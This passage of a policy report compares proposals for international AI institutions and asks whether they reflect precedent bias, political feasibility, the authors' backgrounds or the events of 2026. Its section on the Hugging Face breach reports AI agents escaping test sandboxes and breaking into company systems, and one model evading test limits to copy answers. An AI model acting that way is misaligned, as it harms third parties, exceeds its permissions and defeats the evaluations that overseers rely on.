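People have long drawn lessons from the Baruch Plan, but they disagree on what those lessons are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* revisited it as the United States prepared for a second round of arms talks with the Soviet Union. Some of the AI proposals that Hatz reviews treat it as support for ambitious plans. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests instead that a powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted measures.

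The survivor problem is therefore smaller than it first looks, but it remains. Writers on AI have studied one spectacular failure in depth, the Baruch Plan, and it concerned nuclear technology, as does the most popular successful precedent. They have paid much less attention to failures in other fields, such as the talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons, which Ho and colleagues mention in half a sentence. Biological agents can multiply and model weights can be copied, so those talks may offer more lessons about model weights than the Baruch Plan does.

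## Political feasibility as a rival explanation

Governments rejected the Baruch Plan, and people who design AI institutions know that governments could reject their proposals too. An author might therefore think of a task she considers useful but leave it out of a typology because she expects governments to refuse it. She might also cite the IAEA or ICAO because governments once agreed to create them, which suggests they could agree to something similar again.

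Political feasibility can explain the same gaps as precedent bias without assuming that authors failed to imagine the missing institutions. Authors who leave out the tracing of stolen model weights, for example, may have considered it but not believed that Washington or Beijing would let foreign investigators search computers on their territory.

### What the typologies say about feasibility

All three typologies discuss what governments will accept. Ho and colleagues say more intrusive monitoring makes agreement harder. In LawAI's review, Maas and Villalobos warn that states now tend to extend existing rules or adapt existing bodies, and that international organisations may play a smaller part in world politics than they used to.

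Yet Maas and Villalobos chose to review new institutions, partly because the attention AI was getting in 2023 seemed to make governments more willing to create a landmark institution than in earlier years. Several governments, international organisations and industry leaders had said they supported one. Feasibility was therefore a reason for Maas and Villalobos to consider new bodies as well as a reason to be cautious about them.

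Klein and Patrick give political feasibility the most weight. In their Carnegie Endowment paper, they complain that few experts had explored how rivalry between states would "shape, and likely constrain" AI institutions. They expect treaties to be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term because negotiating and ratifying them is laborious. They also point out that the major powers and the leading companies are each competing for the rewards of AI, so both have reason to resist regulation.

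But these doubts rarely remove a function from a list. Ho and colleagues keep "monitor compliance". Klein and Patrick keep collective security, which in their version includes preparing for AI that might threaten human survival. They instead adjust the form of the institutions, expecting nonbinding declarations to come before treaties and small groups of like-minded countries to act where a worldwide body would get stuck.

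In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, openly rejected, for political reasons, the idea of halting AI development. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, he said it was "too late to call for a halt", mainly because of superpower rivalry and companies' financial incentives. Ho and colleagues never openly reject a rapid-response function for such reasons, and Maas and Villalobos do not cite feasibility when they explain their own omissions.

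Their silence does not rule feasibility out, but it means that the typologies themselves offer little direct evidence that feasibility shortened their lists.

### Proposals that set feasibility aside

Authors who do not worry about what governments will accept should avoid the gaps that concern about feasibility causes, and they should have less reason to copy the IAEA. Four proposals include powers that governments would be very reluctant to grant, which allows a rough comparison.

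The best-known proposal comes from three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who called in 2023 for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts". The newsletter Regroup Playbook quotes their description of an authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely companies deploy a system. This goes further than the precedent they cited, since the IAEA can inspect a reactor but cannot order a country to shut it down.

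Al Ramiah and colleagues also draw on the IAEA in their system for halting large training runs. They deal with speed by keeping the compute threshold up to date, but a finished model that leaked would largely be outside their controls.

The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), with its worldwide monopoly on developing advanced AI, would avoid all three alleged blind spots. A single secure laboratory would hold the weights, nobody would be racing it, and companies would no longer build frontier AI. MAGIC draws more on the Baruch Plan than on the IAEA. It would not address models that people had already downloaded.

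Bremmer and Suleyman's Geotechnology Stability Board, which Maas and Villalobos group with a financial body, addresses copying directly through its power to censor uploads.

Two of the four proposals therefore still build on the IAEA. Both are so drastic that caution about what governments would accept is unlikely to explain that choice. Four proposals are too few to show how common this is, however, and feasibility could still plausibly be the reason. People with drastic proposals may need a familiar name most, because, as Hatz found, nuclear history makes such proposals harder to dismiss.

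The IAEA is also an odd choice for an author who wants an easy agreement. Vadim Kozyulin, a political scientist at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control. He said that calls for a comprehensive ban were politically understandable but that supporters had to explain how it would be verified, and he considered verification practically impossible. States may keep their most advanced work secret, and AI has a very large number of users, spreads quickly, can be built into many other systems, and often has both civilian and military uses. He added that the Pentagon's position would matter a great deal, since the American military understands how hard AI is to control.

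Kozyulin comments only briefly and does not discuss counting chips, which Baker thought governments could make workable with enough preparation. The comments are a better argument against a complete ban than against a narrow agreement on large data centres. But they show that feasibility and technical fit are hard to separate. Critics say the nuclear precedent does not suit something that spreads so easily, and Kozyulin expects no such agency for much the same reason.

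### What governments proposed in 2026

Authors writing in 2023 had to guess what governments would accept. By late 2026 there was some evidence. Regroup Playbook cites an internal UN report that almost two thirds of the leaders who spoke at the General Assembly in September raised AI. Their proposals differed widely:

- Türkiye wanted a UN convention on AI, and Singapore a framework convention, which sets out principles and institutions first and leaves much of the detail for later, as the UN's climate treaty did.
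- Britain proposed global principles.
- Germany and Singapore called for mandatory testing and for countries to report incidents.
- Austria wanted a legal instrument on autonomous weapons.
- The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, suggested a framework for assessing risks.

Singapore's proposal borrows from two existing bodies. Balakrishnan cited the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) for setting technical standards and the IAEA for verification, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*. He said the fundamental problem was that countries do not trust one another, and suggested starting with scientific cooperation, such as comparable tests and quick cross-border reporting of serious incidents. Some legislators want to move faster, and 58 of them from 36 countries had by 23 November signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to start negotiating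 a convention, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

#### The declaration led by Finland and Norway

On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The first signatories were leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission, and Regroup Playbook later counted more than 30 countries. The United States and China did not sign.

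The declaration is one page long and contains three requests. The first is for companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. The second is for governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. The third is for UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

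The declaration's phrase "explore creating" commits nobody to an agency. The proposed role is still interesting because the agency would respond to sudden change by calling governments together when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. None of Ho and colleagues' eight functions does this. The declaration also addresses companies directly, although it cannot bind them. It does not cover what to do with copied model weights.

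#### The United States, China and the companies

The two leading AI powers chose a narrower arrangement. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported the deal after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in November that the two countries would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and have a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Nothing he described would let either country inspect the other.

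Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. He also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. The two governments can evidently agree on warnings and principles while competing over the technology.

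The American government has preferred voluntary commitments at home. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI, which The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes as mainly self-regulation. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Companies are themselves parties to this accord, whereas no company is a party to any of the five favourite precedents. But only one government signed it, and nobody can enforce it in court.

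Governments can also be much tougher with companies on their own territory. Biometric Update reports that in June 2026 a US directive required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after someone reported a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. A government can therefore already halt an AI service at short notice, but the US government has shown little sign that it would let an international agency do the same.

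#### The UN's slower track

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the UN's main forum for governments on AI. It brings all countries together to talk and to hear the scientific panel's findings, but it does not inspect or license anyone. The General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December 2026 to build support before the Dialogue meets in May 2027.

Guterres backed the idea of an IAEA for AI in 2023, soon after OpenAI's founders proposed it. At a conference in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he instead asked states to develop, within a year, a "principles-based multilateral framework" for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). A framework is easier to agree on than an inspectorate, so he may have reduced his request to what governments would accept. He may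 still want an agency later.

Nuclear comparisons continue. In September, AFP reported in Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) that a candidate to succeed Guterres had made one too.

The year's events look much like the regime complex that Klein and Patrick predicted, with several overlapping arrangements and few binding rules. They partly support Maas and Villalobos's point that states prefer to adapt existing bodies. The ITU, for example, launched a group on identity standards for AI agents in July, backed by 54 governments. But governments have not given up on new institutions. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* presents as part of China's contribution to global governance.

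### Which gaps feasibility explains

The table uses these events to compare the two explanations, each in its simplest form, on particular tasks. On the precedent explanation, authors list the tasks that the five favourite bodies perform and omit the rest. On the feasibility explanation, they list the tasks that the main AI powers will accept and leave out those the powers will refuse. The comparison is this report's own reading of the texts and the 2026 record, and it does not appear in any published study.

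| Task | Do any of the five bodies perform it? | Have the United States and China agreed to it? | What precedent predicts | What feasibility predicts | What Ho and colleagues did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking whether countries comply | Yes, the IAEA, ICAO and FATF | No | Listed | Left out | Listed |
| Warning other countries of serious incidents | Yes, the IAEA | Yes, with each other | Listed | Listed | Left out |
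| Convening states when AI crosses a capability threshold | No | No | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Tracing copies of stolen weights | No | No | Left out | Left out | Left out |

Feasibility correctly predicts two of the four rows, and precedent predicts three. This small difference comes entirely from the first row, which has another good explanation. Ho and colleagues derived their functions from problems, and monitoring belongs on such a list regardless of whether an existing body performs it or governments like it.

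The second row is a problem for both explanations. Warnings about incidents have a nuclear precedent, and they turned out to be one of the few things the two rival states would agree to. If Ho and colleagues had been choosing tasks by political feasibility, incident warnings should have been near the top of the list. They left warnings out and included monitoring, despite their doubts about monitoring.

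This comparison benefits from hindsight. Ho and colleagues wrote in 2023, three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Governments often want warning systems only after something has gone wrong, as they did after Chernobyl, so in 2023 the idea may not have seemed urgent or particularly popular. Explaining the list requires knowing what Ho and colleagues expected at the time, and the events of 2026 are only a rough guide to that.

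Expectations about feasibility also change quickly. Maas and Villalobos saw a favourable moment for new institutions in 2023. In March 2024, Klein and Patrick wrote that the search for a single institution had faded. By September 2026, more than 30 countries were ready to explore creating one. A typology that omits a task because governments would refuse it may therefore be out of date within two or three years. Readers will not know to put the task back unless the authors explained why they omitted it.

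Feasibility explains the form of the proposed institutions better than it explains their functions. It gives a simple reason why authors expect declarations before treaties. It may also explain why they are reluctant to give companies votes, since governments would have to share power. In the White House accord, a government accepted promises directly from companies, but this does not show that governments would let companies vote on rules.

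### When a precedent is evidence of feasibility

Authors often use precedent to judge feasibility, although this report has so far treated the two as rivals. Baker did this openly when he compared the obstacles to an AI treaty with those that nuclear negotiators had overcome. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) also reason from precedent, but more broadly, arguing that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do so for AI.

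This is a reasonable way to argue, but it is biased against tasks that no institution has performed. Suppose an author considers including an agency that would trace stolen model weights. She looks for a case in which governments agreed to something similar, finds none, and concludes that they never would. The lack of precedent made the task seem infeasible, so she left it out. Precedent bias and political feasibility both correctly explain the gap, and it makes little sense to ask which one really caused it.

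The lack of a precedent is weak evidence that governments will refuse something. No worldwide agency inspected nuclear sites until governments created the IAEA in 1957. A precedent can also be misleading. The NPT does not oblige the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept inspections, so the IAEA is good evidence that countries will accept them when they lack the most dangerous technology. But an AI agency would mainly need to inspect the United States and China, which are in the position of the nuclear powers. Authors who cite the IAEA to show that such an agency is realistic overlook this difference.

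A politician can also like a precedent and still doubt that others will accept it. In *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져*, the South Korean broadcaster SBS reported on a Politico interview with Stubb and Støre. Stubb said he would prefer a new body like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that people would not reject the idea just because it involved the UN. SBS took this as a reference to Trump's scepticism about the UN. Støre suggested that the G7 and the G20 could take up the issue, since they are more focused than the UN. The IAEA was the model for the new body, but feasibility affected where the two leaders thought it could be set up.

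The published typologies do not let us separate the two influences this neatly, but their drafts might. If Ho and colleagues listed a way to trace stolen weights in an early version of their typology and removed it after someone said governments would never agree, feasibility would be the better explanation. If the idea never came up in any draft or discussion, precedent bias would become more plausible, though they might have missed it for other reasons.

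## Who wrote the typologies, and when

Drafts might show why a task was dropped from a typology, but they are hard to get. The authors' employers, fields and publication dates are easier to find. If the authors' backgrounds caused the omissions, these should vary with employer and field. A typology should lack tasks that became urgent only after it was written if the omissions depend on when it was written.

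### Three author lists

Three of the eleven people who wrote Ho and colleagues' typology worked at Google DeepMind (Ho, Barnhart and Dafoe), and one worked at OpenAI (Brundage). Hadfield was at the University of Toronto and also did contract work for OpenAI. The other six worked at universities in Britain, Canada and the United States. At least six of the eleven are political scientists, while Bengio is a computer scientist and Hadfield works on law and economics. None of them listed an international organisation or a safety regulator as an employer.

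The other two typologies have two authors each. LawAI, then called the Legal Priorities Project, published the review by Maas and Villalobos. Maas (2024), in *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI*, lists positions at LawAI and the University of Cambridge. Klein and Patrick wrote theirs for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington. The table also includes the grades for speed and companies from the earlier comparison.

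| Typology | Published | Where the authors worked | Speed | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | July 2023 | Two AI companies and several universities | Named as a difficulty | Named as a difficulty |
| Maas and Villalobos | September 2023 | A legal research organisation | Given a function | Named as a difficulty |
| Klein and Patrick | March 2024 | A foreign-policy think tank | Given a function | Named as a difficulty |

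All three typologies get the same grade on companies, so that column doesn't support the idea that employers mattered most. If employers did, the team with four company employees should have been the most reluctant to give companies duties.

Chowdhury, one of Ho's co-authors, had proposed a global body that could make decisions binding on AI companies, and the typology cites her article. The team therefore knew of the idea, yet did not make it a function or a firm feature of any of their institutions. Her colleagues from the companies may have disliked it. Eleven people may also have found it easier to agree on less, or may have thought that binding companies was a matter of legal form and did not belong on a list of tasks. We can't tell which from the author list.

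Ho and colleagues' typology has a lower grade for speed than the other two. It also differs from them in its date, the precedents it cites, and the size, employers and disciplines of its team. Any of these differences could explain the lower grade, and three typologies are too few to tell which do.

The three teams also knew one another's work. Eight months before Stewart Patrick's own typology appeared, Ho and colleagues thanked him for his input. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) cites a later report that Trager, from Ho's team, wrote with Maas and others. Ideas that the typologies share may have spread through this circle, regardless of where its members worked or which precedents they favoured.

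### The same authors on national regulation

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), also from July 2023, allows a better comparison because five of Ho's eleven authors worked on it too. Anderljung and colleagues propose rules that governments could apply to AI developers. They want the procedures for updating safety standards to allow "rapid iteration to keep pace with the technology". They also want developers to keep monitoring a model after release, and to repeat the risk assessment and change the safeguards if they learn something important about what it can do.

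Ho and colleagues' eight functions include neither idea, yet almost half of the team put their names to both ideas in the same month. This fits the division of labour suggested in the typology's footnotes, where national regulators and developers both deal with sudden changes. The footnote on monitoring after release cites Anderljung and colleagues.

This evidence has limits. The paper by Anderljung and colleagues has 24 authors, who state that being listed does not mean agreeing with every claim. Neither paper argues that an international body should stay out of emergencies. But a division of labour explains the gap without assuming that the example of the IAEA or ICAO limited what anyone imagined, and this explanation does not depend on what governments would accept.

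### How Microsoft chose its experts

According to the foreword to Microsoft's 2024 volume, the project began in 2023, when company staff noticed that discussions of AI policy kept mentioning the five favourite bodies and the Financial Stability Board. They did some research and asked colleagues to recommend people who had studied these bodies or taken part in them. In October 2023, they brought the group to Microsoft's campus in Redmond for a one-day workshop.

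Each expert then contributed to a chapter. Christopher Llewellyn Smith, who ran CERN in the 1990s, wrote about CERN. Trevor Findlay covered the IAEA, David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz covered ICAO, and Diana Liverman and Youba Sokona covered the IPCC. Christina Parajon Skinner wrote about FATF and the other financial bodies. Julia Morse, whose research on FATF's lists was mentioned earlier, contributed a historical overview.

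Microsoft's choice of bodies therefore determined which experts it invited, and their case studies supplied its four functions. If Microsoft had picked the chemical weapons inspectorate instead of CERN, it would have invited someone who knew how inspectors visit private factories, and "inspecting companies" might have ended up on the list.

This supports precedent bias, because the bodies came before the functions. It supports the background explanation equally well, because people at a workshop talk about what they know. In Microsoft's case the two explanations describe successive steps in one process, so evidence for one is also evidence for the other. Separating them would require asking an aviation lawyer what AI needs, without mentioning ICAO, and seeing whether she still described ICAO.

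The first function on Microsoft's list is to monitor and manage severe AI risks, and the foreword compares this kind of work to that of the Financial Stability Board. Adding Microsoft's list to the earlier finding gives three typologies that cite the Board and provide for emerging dangers, while Ho and colleagues do neither. This fits precedent bias, though Microsoft's case adds little, since the company built its list from the bodies it had chosen. Its list does, however, count against the idea that working for an AI company makes people overlook emergencies.

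Microsoft's interests may show more clearly in how it divides the work. It describes three layers of governance, with industry standards first, national regulation second and international governance third. National regulations would build on agreed standards that companies had helped to write. Self-interest could easily explain this arrangement, but so could precedent, since Microsoft says it drew the lesson from aviation, nuclear power and finance, and industry experts do help to draft ICAO's standards.

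### Authors from other regions

In their Carnegie Endowment paper, Klein and Patrick observe that AI's benefits have attracted less attention in international governance than its dangers. They suggest this may be because prominent initiatives include too few policymakers from the Global South, where debates have focused more on what AI could do for development.

All three typologies from Britain and North America include access to AI, and Ho and colleagues devote two of their eight functions to developing AI systems and making them available. Region therefore does not seem to have kept access off the lists, but it may still affect how much thought a function gets, since listing one takes only a line.

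Another possibility is that authors from elsewhere would start from different bodies. The few available examples mostly point the other way:

- Youba Sokona, a Malian energy expert and former vice-chair of the IPCC, wrote about the IPCC for Microsoft, but that was the subject Microsoft had given him.
- Yi Zeng, a leading Chinese expert on AI governance, signed the open letter in *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023), which asked for a "CERN for AI safety" and a compliance commission similar to the IAEA.
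- Singapore's foreign minister cited the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union in 2026.
- K. VijayRaghavan, formerly the Indian government's chief scientific adviser, co-wrote a 2023 article in the *Hindustan Times* that asked the G20 to set up a panel on technological change. This starts from a different body, but Ho and colleagues cite it as a proposal for the kind of scientific panel that they compare to the IPCC.

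People who sign a letter often have little say over its wording, and four examples cannot represent most of the world. A typology from a much broader group would be better evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has an advisory panel with members from Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and many other countries, but the panel does not endorse any particular policy, so it has not produced a list of functions.

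### The Hugging Face breach

The best way to date the typologies is against an event that none of their authors could have known about. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 real software flaws that AI agents try to turn into working attacks. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports that the models escaped their restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

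| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July | The agents attack Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent, without knowing whose it was |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its own models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish an analysis |

Attribution took about ten days (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*). In the meantime, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI, the company responsible for the accident, itself asked METR and Redwood to investigate and told them to look only at 7–13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

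Several of the functions Ho and colleagues describe could have helped before 11 July. An international standard might have told developers to disconnect such tests from the internet, and auditors might have noticed that OpenAI had not done so. Safety researchers might have designed a better test environment. After the attack, a scientific commission could have included the case in its next assessment.

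None of the eight functions would have been much use during the ten days. Hugging Face needed somebody who could ask every major developer whether its agents were loose, collect the answers and warn other possible victims. Ho and colleagues define "monitor compliance" as audits, evaluations, certificates and licences, so it would have to be stretched to cover this. Developing AI, distributing it and controlling its inputs are even further from what Hugging Face needed.

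It is less obvious that the job required an *international* body. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American, so an American agency could have done it. MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that a coalition of AI policy and safety leaders asked the US government for an independent investigation.

Other incidents crossed borders. InfoCom reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, evaded the limits of a test environment based on a British government framework and copied answers from GitHub, an American site. No single country's regulator could easily have investigated this. InfoCom also reports that two of the companies that Anthropic's models broke into during tests learned of the breach only from Anthropic, which suggests that victims cannot always be relied on to report breaches.

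### What scientists asked for afterwards

CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that around 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter about such failures on 13 October 2026. By 19 October it had 499 signatures. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the letter's three recommendations. Organisations that build, use or test AI models capable of cyberattacks should at first keep them disconnected from the internet by default. A new international body should set standards for safely giving such models more access, and should record containment failures. Organisations must report those failures to the body, which would eventually publish them.

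Ho and colleagues' typology covers the standards but not the registry. Compulsory reporting would also give AI developers a direct duty to an international body. That would earn the top grade for companies, a grade none of the three typologies reached. But the letter is only a request, and the news site Arab48 points out that publishing it gives the proposed body no legal power over any laboratory.

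Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren't made, scientists warn* names Bengio and Hadfield, both co-authors of Ho's typology, as signatories. Bengio had also signed the October 2023 letter that asked for limits on training compute, a joint safety laboratory and a compliance commission. His background was much the same in 2026, but the requests he supported had changed. We would expect this if events determine which functions people list.

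However, the requests had begun to change well before the breach. In a September 2024 letter, scientists asked countries to create authorities that respond to AI incidents and, in the longer term, a new international body (Fortune, 2024). The website of the group behind the letter, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists Bengio as a signatory.

Other authors had taken up incident reporting by then. The proposal for an incident database in LawAI's review dates from 2023. According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), one existing database already contained more than 2,000 reports of harm from AI, and the OECD had set up an expert group to design a reporting framework. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) discussed reporting of harmful AI incidents and drew on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, an American scheme that gives people some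 immunity when they report mistakes. In this case, the existing aviation scheme helped authors develop the task rather than overlook it.

The breach therefore did not create the idea of a registry, though it probably made the idea more urgent. David Lie, a computer scientist who helped draft the October letter, told BetaKit that models escaping during tests had prompted the letter (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

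Lie also said that the drafters had consulted people in both AI and computer security. Security specialists routinely isolate dangerous software and keep records of breaches, so the letter's requests may reflect their profession as well as the summer's news. Comparing Bengio's two letters cannot rule this out, because the people who shaped the text may have had different backgrounds each time, even though his was the same.

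### Whether events determine the functions

LawAI's review listed emergency response only two months after Ho and colleagues had left it out, and nothing like the Hugging Face breach happened in between. Date therefore cannot explain that difference, although it may explain why a registry received so much more support in 2026 than in 2023.

People also drew very different conclusions from the same incidents. The American coalition wanted a national investigation, while the scientists wanted an international registry. CNA reports that the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, considered the EU's existing AI law sufficient to deal with rogue systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and saw the incidents mainly as engineering failures. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the letter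 as partly agreeing with him, calling some of the breaches "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". After an accident, people can agree that something needs fixing and still disagree about whether a company, a government or an international body should fix it.

Precedents then came back into the discussion. Arab48 reports that Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed the letter, defended the proposed body by comparing it to air accident investigations, which let the whole industry learn from accidents. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had meanwhile discussed a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts. BetaKit says the board would regulate the testing and release of models and include a way to report incidents. Its name closely resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, although neither BetaKit nor Global News says where Solomon got it.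 Walsh and Solomon were both responding to recent accidents, so a familiar institution may have helped them explain a need they had already noticed.

A major theft of model weights would provide a further test. Break-ins by AI agents, not thefts of a leading model, prompted the October letter, and none of its three recommendations covers tracing copies. If proposals for tracing multiplied after such a theft, with no new institution to imitate, events would seem to influence proposals more than precedents do. If authors still proposed only inspections and standards, precedent bias would become more plausible, though they might also have concluded that tracing was technically hopeless.
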